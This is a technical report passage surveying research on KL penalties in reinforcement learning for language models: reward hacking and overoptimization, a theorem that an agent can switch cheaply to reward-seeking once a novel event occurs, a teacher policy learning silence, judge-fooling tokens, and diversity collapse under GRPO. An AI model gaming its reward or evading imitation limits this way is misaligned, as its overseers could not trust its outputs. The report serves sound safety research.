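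If a model that learns exploits also takes on the other traits of the author it imitates, training that rewards exploits should cause bad behavior elsewhere too. The evidence for this is mixed. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which reward hacking in production training environments led to broader misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports no broader misalignment after training Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b with reinforcement learning alone. A reproduction by the AI Security Institute (AISI) had found some, at low and inconsistent rates. These results don't settle whether exploits bring other traits with them, because a predictor could condition on a narrow habit of gaming tests instead of a generally bad character.

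Hubinger and colleagues call the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail. If the course of training strongly shapes its result, gradient descent might start with a model that predicts a helpful agent, then discard the predictor and keep only the planning machinery. If training instead tends toward the simplest solution regardless of its course, a complicated condition might take more to encode than a simple goal plus the ability to work out what earns reward. They think the hypothesis is more likely to hold in the first case, because fine-tuning starts from a predictor. They also expect that a KL penalty, or mixing further pretraining into the fine-tuning, would help.

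Mode collapse is evidence against the hypothesis, since conditioning would preserve the variety that trained models often lose. Hubinger and colleagues take it as a hint that there may be other, more troubling differences. Stronger evidence would be a model that pursued reward in new situations in ways the pretrained model would not predict under any plausible condition. Korbak and colleagues proved the equivalence only for the exact optimum, so their result can't rule this out.

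### Overoptimization, and whether a KL penalty prevents it

The standard early experiment on exploiting a learned reward is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used one reward function as the true objective and trained policies on a simpler proxy that closely agreed with it on the base policy's outputs. They then tracked the true reward as the KL divergence from the base policy grew. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues describes the relationship as roughly quadratic with a negative leading coefficient, so the true reward rose and then fell.

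Gao and colleagues also found that an explicit KL penalty gave more proxy reward at the same divergence but no more true reward. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that it may not matter much whether developers add a penalty or stop training once the policy has moved a certain distance.

Current models still show the same gap when the scorer is weak. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, with a language model checking each response against a list of criteria. One checker, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of a stronger panel 76–82% of the time. When it was used for training, reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and leveled off. The strongest checker considered, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel 92% of the time but cost substantially more to run.

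Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) made the most direct recent comparison in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained small Qwen 2.5 models on grade-school mathematics with no regularization, a KL penalty, or gradient regularization, which penalizes large policy gradients and so favors policies whose reward changes little when the parameters change slightly. In one set of runs, a rule checked the answer and its format. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, given the correct answer, graded each response from 1 to 5. The table shows true accuracy on test problems.

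| Reward | Model size | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When the judge provided the reward, the 1.5B model trained without the KL penalty became far less accurate than it was before training. In the 0.5B runs, Ackermann and colleagues saw models fool the judge with excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented the collapse at 1.5B, but at 0.5B its advantage was within the variation between runs. With the rule-based reward, the penalty lowered the 0.5B model's accuracy and made almost no difference to the 1.5B model's.

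Ackermann and colleagues also tested learned reward models on general instructions, with GPT-4.1-Nano supplying the preferences and judging the results. A 3B model won 44% of comparisons with reference answers after unregularized training, 53% with a KL penalty and 59% with gradient regularization. The KL penalty thus reduces exploitation of learned scorers, but it isn't the best available method. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularization could favor a wrong answer if the reward is high and flat around it.

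A KL penalty should help most against exploits that the reference almost never produces, such as strings of brackets, because making them common requires a large divergence. It has no such advantage against an exploit the reference already uses about as often as the correct solution. Moya and colleagues prove a more general limit. The training record, including every prompt, response, reward and gradient, does not depend on which accepted responses are correct. A correction that reduces exploits and spares correct responses under one labeling would therefore do the reverse if the labels were swapped. So no method that uses only the policy and the verifier, including regularization, can guarantee fewer exploits without losing correct responses.

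A KL penalty depends on the reference being more likely to produce the correct response than the exploit. This is often a reasonable assumption, but the verifier can't confirm it. Moya and colleagues instead propose auditing whether some accepted responses are actually correct and using the results to correct the updates. In their language-model experiment, this reversed the decline.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

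A reference policy trained on human text only approximates the people who wrote it. Even if someone would never exploit a test, a model of that person may give the exploit a small probability because the training data is too limited to rule it out. Cohen and colleagues show that a KL penalty toward such a model can fail to keep a policy close to how the person would act.

In the first example, the only choice is whether to exploit. A trusted person never exploits, an imitator exploits with probability 0.005, and the trained policy is identical to the imitator. KL(person || imitator) is −log 0.995, or about 0.005 nats, and KL(policy || imitator) is zero. But KL(policy || person) is infinite, because the policy sometimes exploits and the person never does. It stays infinite as the imitator becomes more accurate, unless the imitator's probability of exploiting is exactly zero.

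The problem comes from the directions of the two divergences. Predictive training minimizes KL(person || imitator), which penalizes the imitator heavily for missing behaviors people show but only slightly for adding rare ones they don't. Reinforcement learning then penalizes KL(policy || imitator), which lets the policy use those added behaviors. In the running example, the person never exploits, the imitator exploits 0.5% of the time, and conditioning the imitator on success raises that rate to 20%.

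### Theorem 1: a cheap switch in a new situation

Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues is a stronger result about an agent that acts over a long lifetime. The imitator in the theorem is an ideal Bayesian predictor whose hypotheses about the person's actions are all possible computer programs. Each program starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. This scheme is called Solomonoff induction. The proof has four steps.

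1. Take any program that predicts the person's actions. Write a second program that behaves identically until some event E first occurs, then searches for a policy with nearly maximal reward and follows it.
2. The second program is longer by Δ bits, enough to describe the event, the reward function, the target level of reward and a search procedure. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times that of the first.
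3. Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions. No amount of earlier data can change their relative weights.
4. When E happens, at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight is on programs that now seek reward. A policy that does the same has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ log 2 nats, however long it continues.

If Δ were 30 bits, for instance, the imitator would give this behavior a probability of at least one in a billion, and switching to it would add at most 21 nats of KL divergence, or about 0.002 nats per action over 10,000 later actions. An agent with a fixed lifetime KL budget could copy the imitator until a suitable event occurred and then use the budget to switch.

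The KL penalty is small only if E has a short description. More training data uses up the simple events, but extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the event of reaching a particular time step, which is always new and sometimes very easy to describe, such as "step one trillion".

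Another measure of distance would not necessarily work better than KL divergence. With a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize reward, even when the base policy perfectly copies the trusted person. A KL limit at least rules out any action to which the base policy gives zero probability.

### The Mixtral experiment

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real model by fine-tuning a policy to play a teacher in conversation with a student. The base model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's lines and served as the reference policy for the teacher. A small classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and that score was the teacher's reward. Episodes lasted 256 tokens.

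A fixed KL penalty per token proved hard to tune, because it was either too weak to restrain a high-scoring strategy or so strong that the policy learned nothing. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a policy network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the episode. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because its agent had learned too little.

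The trained teachers tended to say nothing. An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so a conversation of blank lines receives a steady reward. The 20-nat policy also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the episode. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which staying silent added little, much as in the proof. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the episode length without raising the KL budget, empty replies remained about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20.

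In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the base model to the 20-nat policy 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat policy 84.7%. It also judged the base model more complex and less predictable in 96% and 71% of comparisons.

Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations would contain a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. They infer that the policy was farther from the people behind the data than from the model that imitates them. This inference is reasonable but depends on a guess about real conversations. The experiment shows a policy using a modest KL budget to switch to a simple behavior and stay there. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that high-reward behavior is generally simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its score.

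### A pessimistic imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian average with a minimum. The imitator keeps a set of the most credible hypotheses about the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remaining probability is the chance that the imitator asks a human for help.

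Suppose we give weight 0.75 to the hypothesis that the person never uses an exploit, and 0.25 to the hypothesis that they use one 2% of the time. The Bayesian average gives exploits a probability of 0.5%. The pessimistic imitator gives honest attempts 98%, exploits 0% and requests for help 2%. Any policy with a finite KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator will never use an exploit.

The guarantee holds whenever the true description of the person is in the credible set. The imitator's probability for each action is then no higher than the person's, so a policy within a given divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the person. A parameter α sets how much weight a hypothesis needs to stay in the set. If α is less than δ times the true description's starting weight, that description stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The description of a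 complicated person has a tiny starting weight, so α must be tiny too. The set is then large, and its hypotheses will often make different predictions.

The number of requests could therefore be large. Cohen and other colleagues proved earlier that the cubes of the help probabilities have a finite sum over infinite time, so requests become rarer. But a probability of t^−0.4 at step t satisfies this condition and would mean about 6,600 requests in the first million steps. The ideal imitator also cannot be computed, and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical approximation they would trust where a catastrophe is possible. They add that staying close to human behavior may limit how far such a system could exceed human ability.

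### What critics can reject

The theorem assumes an imitator that never rules out any program, and real networks may treat sudden changes of behavior quite differently. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there is a warning about better predictors in general. The numerical bound is also hard to apply, because Δ depends on the programming language and on an unknown constant. Nobody can say whether a 10-nat budget is above or below Δ for a given model.

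A more important assumption is that nearly maximal reward requires unacceptable behavior. This is plausible for a capable agent that could seize control of its own reward, but not for a mathematics problem with a sound verifier, where a correct answer already earns the maximum. The theorem shows that a policy can achieve high reward with little divergence from the reference policy, but a separate argument is needed to show that high reward involves unacceptable behavior.

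In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a commenter suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales, for instance to summaries of the text as well as to its tokens, because strange behavior should look strange in summary. However, summarizing the texts can't increase the KL divergence between two distributions over them. A penalty on summaries would therefore help only if its reference ruled out strange behavior better than the original imitator does.

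*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead changes the agent's beliefs about reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a very large negative reward possible. After a long run of high rewards, it avoids untested schemes because it has much to lose.

The assumption that the imitated people can be trusted fits current language models least well. Many kinds of people wrote the pretraining text, including some who cheat on tests. A perfect imitator of that text would still exploit as often as its writers do. The pessimistic imitator could too, because its guarantee rules out only what the people it imitates would never do.

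## Why trained policies miss the conditioned reference

So far, this report has described what the exactly optimal policy inherits from its reference. Dymetman distinguishes two reasons why trained networks fall short of that optimum. The network may be unable to represent the target distribution, so even its best parameters give a different policy. Dymetman calls this representation gap misspecification. Training may also fail to find the best parameters, which is an optimization gap.

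### One answer is easier to learn than a whole distribution

A language model can memorize one correct answer by giving a single token high probability at each position. Dymetman points out that even an n-gram model, which looks only at the last few tokens, can do this. To match the conditioned reference, the model must instead weight each possible next token by the reference's chance of succeeding after it, at every point where the text could branch. An error at an early branch changes the proportions of everything that follows.

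For some verifiers, no practical model can match the conditioned reference. Suppose the model writes a logic puzzle and then a solution, which the verifier can check quickly. The conditioned reference never produces an unsolvable puzzle, so a model that matched it would have to determine whether a puzzle has a solution while still writing the puzzle. Dymetman cites a 2021 paper by Lin and colleagues for the result that, with some references and simple verifiers, no autoregressive model (one that writes token by token) can match the conditioned reference. Researchers suspect the same is true of rules as simple as requiring a particular word.

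A more ordinary limitation is that a network may have more control over which approach it takes than over whether that approach works. Suppose the reference uses two approaches equally often, and one passes 90% of the time and the other 80%. The conditioned reference uses the better approach 53% of the time. But if training can change only how often the model uses each approach, each one acts like a single response whose reward is its pass rate. The optimal odds in favor of the better approach are then e^(0.1/β), or about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.01. A pass-or-fail reward preserves variety only to the extent that the network can separate successes from failures within each approach.

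### How a small β trades spread for success

The definition of the objective gives a formula for comparing any two policies π and π′, with success rates μ and μ′:

J(π′) − J(π) = (μ′ − μ) − β [ KL(π′ || π_ref) − KL(π || π_ref) ].

If one policy's success rate is higher than another's by δ, it scores higher on the regularized objective unless its KL divergence from the reference is more than δ/β nats larger. A gain of one percentage point in success rate offsets 0.25 nats of additional divergence at β = 0.04 and 10 nats at β = 0.001.

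Dymetman compares two policies in the toy case with five possible responses. One keeps the reference's proportions among the successes but fails 7% of the time, while the other fails only 2% of the time but returns y3 88% of the time.

| Policy | μ | Total variation distance from S | KL to reference | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the proportions | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.912 |
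| Mostly y3 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.931 |

Below β ≈ 0.064, the policy that mostly returns y3 scores higher than the other policy, although it is much farther from the conditioned reference S. S itself scores higher than both, at 0.972 for β = 0.04, but training can't produce it if the network can't represent it. At small β, the objective ranks the policies that the network can represent almost entirely by success rate.

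Concentrating on one response adds little penalty here because each response is fairly likely under the reference, but the penalty can be much larger for long responses. If the reference gives the tokens of a 1,000-token response a geometric mean probability of 0.75, a policy that always returns that response has a divergence of about 288 nats. The penalty is then 11.5 at β = 0.04 and 0.29 at β = 0.001, compared with a reward of 1 for success. Settling on one approach while still varying the wording requires far less divergence. If the approach accounts for a tenth of the reference's successes, using only that approach adds just 2.3 nats to the divergence needed to never fail. At ordinary values of β, the formula therefore predicts that a policy will lose approaches more readily than it will memorize a single response.

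### The bigram experiment

Dymetman tested the argument on an example small enough to compute exactly. Each response is three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. The verifier passes the nine sequences whose first and last tokens match. The reference samples each token using random, mildly uneven probabilities that depend on all the earlier tokens, and it succeeds about 35% of the time. The trained policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. It can't use the first token when sampling the third, so it can't represent the conditioned reference.

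For each value of β, Dymetman ran 8,000 steps of gradient ascent on the KL-regularized objective, using exact gradients instead of estimates from samples. The table shows the resulting policies. Entropy measures how spread out a policy is, and the conditioned reference has an entropy of about 2.0 nats.

| 1/β | β | Entropy | Share of (0,0,0) | Other sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.52 | 37% | many, each with a small share |
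| 5 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 63% | 20% on (1,1,1) and 14% on (2,2,2) |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 97% | 1.7% on (0,2,0) and 0.5% on (0,1,0) |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 99.3% | under 1% in total |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 99.6% | under 1% in total |

At 1/β = 5, the policy passes mainly by copying the previous token and puts 97% of its probability on three sequences. At 1/β = 10, it puts 97% on one sequence. As the success rate approaches 1, the total variation distance from the conditioned reference first falls, because the policy puts less probability on failures, and then rises to about 0.67. Eight random references gave the same pattern.

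The bigram class contains policies much closer to the conditioned reference than the collapsed policy is. The closest one Dymetman found by total variation distance was 0.37 away. The policy with the smallest forward KL to the conditioned reference was at 1.02 nats, compared with about 6.3 for the collapsed policy. But that closer policy succeeded only 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference, so it would be a poor choice for anyone who wanted correct answers.

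A fairer comparison is with other bigram policies that almost never fail. Since the last token depends only on the middle one, a bigram policy can guarantee a match only if the middle token determines both of its neighbors. It can then produce at most three sequences, one for each middle token. One such set is (0,0,0), (1,1,1) and (2,2,2), which accounts for about 51% of the conditioned reference's probability, while (0,0,0) alone accounts for about a third. A bigram policy can get arbitrarily close to producing only these three sequences, in the reference's proportions. Its KL divergence from the reference would be about 0.4 nats lower than that of always returning (0,0,0), so it would score higher at every β.

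Dymetman uses the experiment to illustrate the representation gap, but that gap explains only why a policy that never fails can produce at most three of the nine successful sequences. The further collapse from three sequences to one is an optimization failure, because the objective is higher for a policy that produces all three.

Another of Dymetman's results also points to optimization. When the policy could use both earlier tokens, its class contained the conditioned reference, yet exact gradient descent from the reference still collapsed at small β. Dymetman attributes this to the steep early gradient toward success, which moves the policy to a single sequence before it gets near the target. Starting from a solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse. This suggests lowering β gradually, though Dymetman did not pursue the idea further.

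The experiment shows that a policy can collapse with the KL penalty in place, a perfect verifier and no sampling noise, but not how large the representation gap is for a real language model. A transformer can attend to the first token, so this rule would be trivial for it to represent. The bigram class can't represent the toy reference, whereas fine-tuning normally starts from the reference itself. Dymetman describes the general argument as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

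### Training on the reference's own successes

Rejection sampling avoids both gaps. It draws responses from the reference until one passes the verifier, and that response is an exact sample from the conditioned reference. This takes 1/p draws on average, or 1,000 when p = 0.001, and requires running the verifier every time someone uses the model.

With a pass-or-fail verifier, sampling from the target distribution is feasible, though it takes a lot of compute. Filtered fine-tuning lets a developer do this sampling just once. It draws responses from the reference, discards the failures, and trains the model to predict the rest as ordinary example text. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), however, calls sampling from the target intractable and gives this as the reason that a recent method still minimizes reverse KL to its target.

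*Whatever Remains Must Be True* shows that this minimizes forward KL to the conditioned reference. Only one part of KL(S || π) depends on the policy, the average of −log π(y) over samples from S. The update that reduces it is

Σ S(y) ∇log π(y) = (1/p) E_ref[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ],

where E_ref is an average over responses from the reference. Apart from the factor 1/p, this is the policy gradient for expected reward with samples from the reference in place of samples from the current policy.

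The factor 1/p matters when training covers many prompts. If a developer draws the same number of responses for each prompt and keeps every success, a prompt with p = 0.9 supplies, on average, 900 times as many examples as one with p = 0.001. Collecting the same number of successes for each prompt corrects this, but each success on the harder prompt takes an average of 1,000 draws. Filtered fine-tuning also uses a finite set of examples, which the model can overfit.

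Forward KL trades success against spread very differently from the KL-regularized objective. Let π_S be the policy restricted to its successes and renormalized. Since π(y) = μ π_S(y) for every success,

KL(S || π) = log(1/μ) + KL(S || π_S).

The first term penalizes failures, and the second penalizes distorting the proportions among successes. Raising the success rate from 39% to 100% lowers the divergence by only 0.94 nats, while giving zero probability to any one success makes it infinite. For the bigram policy with the smallest forward KL, failures account for 0.94 of the 1.02 nats. This policy preserves the proportions among successes almost perfectly but fails 61% of the time. If a network could represent the conditioned reference and training could find it, minimizing forward KL and maximizing regularized reward with a very small β would lead to nearly the same policy. Otherwise, the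 two objectives make different tradeoffs between the success rate and the proportions among successes.

### Distributional policy gradients and α-DPG

As training makes a policy better than the reference, it becomes wasteful to keep sampling from the reference. A distributional policy gradient, or DPG, samples from the current policy and corrects for the difference by weighting each response. Its update for forward KL is

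E_π[ ( S(y)/π(y) − 1 ) ∇log π(y) ].

A success gets a positive weight if the policy produces it too rarely and a negative weight if the policy produces it too often. Every failure gets a weight of −1.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True*, which Dymetman co-wrote, generalizes this to α-DPG, with the weight

min( (S(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1, M ).

The experiments used a cap of M = 10. The algorithm also subtracts the average weight of the other responses to the same prompt. At α = 0, the uncapped update minimizes forward KL. As α approaches 1, the ratio's exponent approaches zero, so all successes get nearly the same weight and the method becomes REINFORCE. Intermediate values minimize α-divergences, a family that runs from forward KL to reverse KL.

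The table applies these rules to the toy policy that mostly returns y3. Each weight is relative to the policy's average.

| Response | π(y) | S(y) | REINFORCE | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | +0.02 | +3.00 | +1.19 | +0.022 |
| y2 | 0.05 | 0.44 | +0.02 | +7.80 | +2.16 | +0.023 |
| y3 | 0.88 | 0.36 | +0.02 | −0.59 | −0.17 | +0.020 |
| y4, y5 | 0.01 each | 0 | −0.98 | −1.00 | −0.81 | −0.979 |

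REINFORCE gives all three successes the same weight. At α = 0 and α = 0.5, the update makes y3 less likely and the neglected successes more likely.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a related correction that divides the reward by the policy's probability of the outcome. The reference doesn't appear in that ratio, so without a KL penalty the method's target gives equally rewarded outcomes equal probabilities instead of keeping their proportions under the reference.

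To compute S(y), α-DPG needs the reference's success probability p for each prompt. It estimates p by averaging π_ref(y) r(y)/π(y) over the policy's samples, with a lower limit of 0.0001. The experiments used only four samples per prompt, but estimating p from 128 reference samples instead brought no clear improvement. If all four responses are identical, subtracting the average leaves every weight at zero, so the method can correct a loss of variety only while the responses still differ.

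Variance is a larger problem. If the policy almost never produces a success that is common under the reference, the ratio S(y)/π(y) is enormous when that success does appear. Without the cap, training was unstable for α of about 0.5 or less. The cap stabilizes training, but the algorithm then no longer exactly minimizes the original divergence.

### Results on formal proofs

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* tested α-DPG on proving mathematical theorems in Lean, a system that checks formal proofs automatically. All methods started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, and trained on about 10,000 solvable problems. The table shows results on 200 other problems, with 256 attempts at each. The main GRPO baseline had no KL penalty and did not divide rewards by the group's standard deviation.

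| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely successes | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| Training on pass@k | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

The α-DPG model with α = 0.25 solved 177 of the 200 problems at least once, compared with 173 for the starting model and 162 for GRPO without a penalty. Its success rate on a single attempt was 8 points lower than GRPO's. At α = 0.999, both scores were close to GRPO's, as expected from the update rule.

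The advantage over the better baselines is small. The model with α = 0.25 solved only three more problems than GRPO with β = 0.1, and the bonus for unlikely successes did about as well as α = 0.9. Changing α from 0.96 to 0.97 lowered pass@256 from 86.0% to 81.5%, which suggests that differences of a few points may be noise. The results support using α to choose between single-attempt accuracy and coverage, but they come from one task and one starting model.

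The proofs also became less varied under GRPO. The Shannon entropy of the earlier theorems they used was 4.14 for the starting model, 3.87 for α = 0.25, and 2.60 for GRPO without a penalty. On one problem chosen for closer study, that GRPO model wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts.

These results complicate the common explanation that reverse KL causes diversity collapse. The GRPO model that narrowed most had no KL penalty, and adding a reverse KL penalty toward the reference raised pass@256 by 6 points. That penalty keeps the policy close to the reference. The full objective, reward plus penalty, corresponds to reverse KL to the tilted policy, and it can favor concentration when the policy can't match that target. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to the fact that the objective doesn't depend on how a policy divides probability among correct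 answers. This explains why the objective doesn't prevent the narrowing, but not what causes it.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* suggests trying to separate the two gaps by starting training with a small α and raising it gradually. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at high α throughout, the training path would explain the difference. If both ended with the same coverage, the cause would be which of the policies the network can represent is best under that divergence.

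### Changing the divergence in the penalty

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reward but replaces the reverse KL penalty with forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric. The penalty pulls the policy toward the full reference, including its failures, rather than toward the conditioned reference.

However, their procedure blurs this distinction. Before training, they sample eight responses to each prompt from the reference. If at least six are correct (seven for Qwen models), the prompt goes into a "near-perfect" set. They then draw one more response and keep the prompt in that set only if the response is correct. Training on these prompts uses only the divergence loss, computed on the stored correct response. Training on all other prompts uses only the reward.

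The stored responses are all correct, so on the near-perfect prompts the forward KL version amounts to filtered fine-tuning, and its target is the conditioned reference S. The two targets, S and π_ref, are close on these prompts, since KL(S || π_ref) is only 0.29 nats when p = 0.75. They differ much more on harder prompts, but the method uses neither as a target there.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on Bird, a set of database-query problems. Spider is another such set. Greedy accuracy is the model's accuracy when it takes the most likely token at each step.

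| Method | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| Jensen–Shannon on all prompts | 57.4% | 76.6% | 71.8% | 90.3% |

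Forward KL did clearly better than reverse KL on Spider, but the two were almost tied on Bird, where both left pass@16 below the starting model's. Pass@16 on Bird rose above that level only when the divergence loss was applied to all prompts, and greedy accuracy then fell below GRPO's. Li and colleagues warn that on hard prompts this setting relies on a single correct response, which the model can simply imitate.

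The largest difference appeared on mathematics problems, which were not part of this training. The average score fell from 60.4 for the starting model to 52.4 with GRPO and 48.5 with the reverse KL penalty, but was 61.0 with forward KL. However, Li and colleagues also changed which prompts receive a penalty and added regular training on the starting model's correct answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the direction of the divergence.

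Lambert explains why forward KL does not necessarily protect old knowledge. Training on examples of a new task minimizes forward KL to a target that covers only that task, and spreading the policy to cover this target can take probability away from what the model already knew. Reinforcement learning can instead shift the responses it samples toward higher reward and leave other responses unchanged. In Li and colleagues' method, forward KL does help the model retain old knowledge, because the examples come from the starting model.

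Forward KL can also preserve too much randomness in the output. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL to the reference worked better than forward KL for mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, probably for this reason. That method uses the divergence to assign credit to individual tokens, so the result may not carry over to an ordinary KL penalty.

Even an exact optimum under a forward KL penalty can be highly concentrated if approaches differ in reward. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) bounds the total share of all approaches other than the best by β times their share under the reference, divided by the smallest gap in reward between the best approach and any other. In the example of two approaches that pass 90% and 80% of the time, the weaker one has at most 5% of the probability at β = 0.01. That is far more than the one part in 22,000 it gets under the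 usual penalty, but far less than its 47% share under the conditioned reference.

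## GRPO with and without its KL term: what the updates favor

The original GRPO includes a KL term, but its updates don't quite maximize the KL-regularized objective. Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation changes the balance between reward and penalty, and the usual code for the penalty enforces a different divergence. Several recent versions remove the KL term by setting β to zero. The update rule then determines which of the many successful policies training reaches.

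### Dividing by the standard deviation

With a pass-or-fail reward, the expected reward is μ and the standard deviation of the reward is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). If the group is large and the penalty is exact, GRPO's average update on one prompt follows

(1/σ) ∇μ − β ∇KL(π || π_ref) = (1/σ) [ ∇μ − βσ ∇KL(π || π_ref) ].

The expression in brackets is the gradient of the ordinary objective with βσ in place of β. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, therefore call βσ the effective coefficient. It is β/2 when half the responses succeed and about β/10 when 99% do, so the penalty weakens as the policy improves. Group size limits this weakening. A single failure among G responses has an advantage of −√(G − 1), and the effective coefficient never falls below β/√(G − 1). That minimum is about β/8 for the groups of 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, while for groups of two the coefficient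 stays at β.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the consequences for an idealized GRPO with an exact KL penalty, no clipping and a full optimization in every round. Each round computes advantages from the success rate of the previous policy, μ_old, and its optimum satisfies

log( μ_new / (1 − μ_new) ) = log( p / (1 − p) ) + 1 / ( β √( μ_old(1 − μ_old) + ε ) ),

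where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is the log-odds formula for the tilted policy, with a coefficient that changes from round to round. Every round reweights the reference by correctness alone, so normalization never disturbs the proportions among successes.

Mroueh proves that if the success rate settles, it settles at a value higher than p. But it may not settle. For example, with β = 5, p = 0.001 and ε = 10^-5, the formula takes the success rate from 0.1% to 35% and then back down to 0.15%, because dividing by σ magnifies the reward much more when successes are rare.

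Mroueh also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics for one epoch with β = 0.1, which raised its average success rate on test questions from 21% to 37.5%. At that β, the formula adds about 20 or more to the log-odds, so the ideal policy would succeed over 99% of the time even on questions that the reference solves once in a million attempts. The formula describes an optimum on training prompts, and one epoch of training evidently leaves the model far from that success rate on new ones. As predicted, though, questions that the starting model never solved mostly stayed unsolved.

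### The divergence that the code enforces

GRPO estimates its KL penalty from sampled responses using K3, one of three estimators that practitioners use, usually called K1, K2 and K3. Let w = π_ref(y)/π(y).

| Estimator | Formula | Average value | Average gradient, if used as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −log w | reverse KL to the reference | zero |
| K2 | ½ (log w)² | only approximately reverse KL | that of reverse KL |
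| K3 | −log w + w − 1 | reverse KL to the reference | that of forward KL |

Over samples from the policy, w averages 1, so the extra w − 1 in K3 leaves the average unchanged while generally making the estimate less noisy. The trouble comes from differentiating it. The code samples some responses, computes K3 for each, and differentiates the result as if the samples would stay the same under a slightly different policy. The true gradient has a second part, because changing the policy also changes which responses it produces. Without that part, the gradient for one response is

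∇K3 = (1 − w) ∇log π(y).

The first term averages to zero because probabilities sum to 1. The second leaves

−Σ π(y) w ∇log π(y) = −Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref || π).

Tang and Munos (2025) derive this result in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the same gradient as they do for each of the three estimators. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) also classes K3 as biased when used as a loss, and notes that popular implementations use it that way. Some of these papers call KL(π_ref || π) the reverse KL.

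Tang and Munos add that the regularization is accidental. Multiplying w − 1 by any number λ gives another estimator with the right average, but its gradient is λ ∇KL(π_ref || π). All of the pull toward the reference therefore comes from a term meant to reduce noise.

### What the optimum becomes

Suppose for now that the estimator applies to whole responses. GRPO without normalization then maximizes E[r] − β KL(π_ref || π). At the maximum, the slope with respect to every π(y) must equal the same constant c, which keeps the probabilities summing to 1:

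r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) = c, so π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (c − r(y)).

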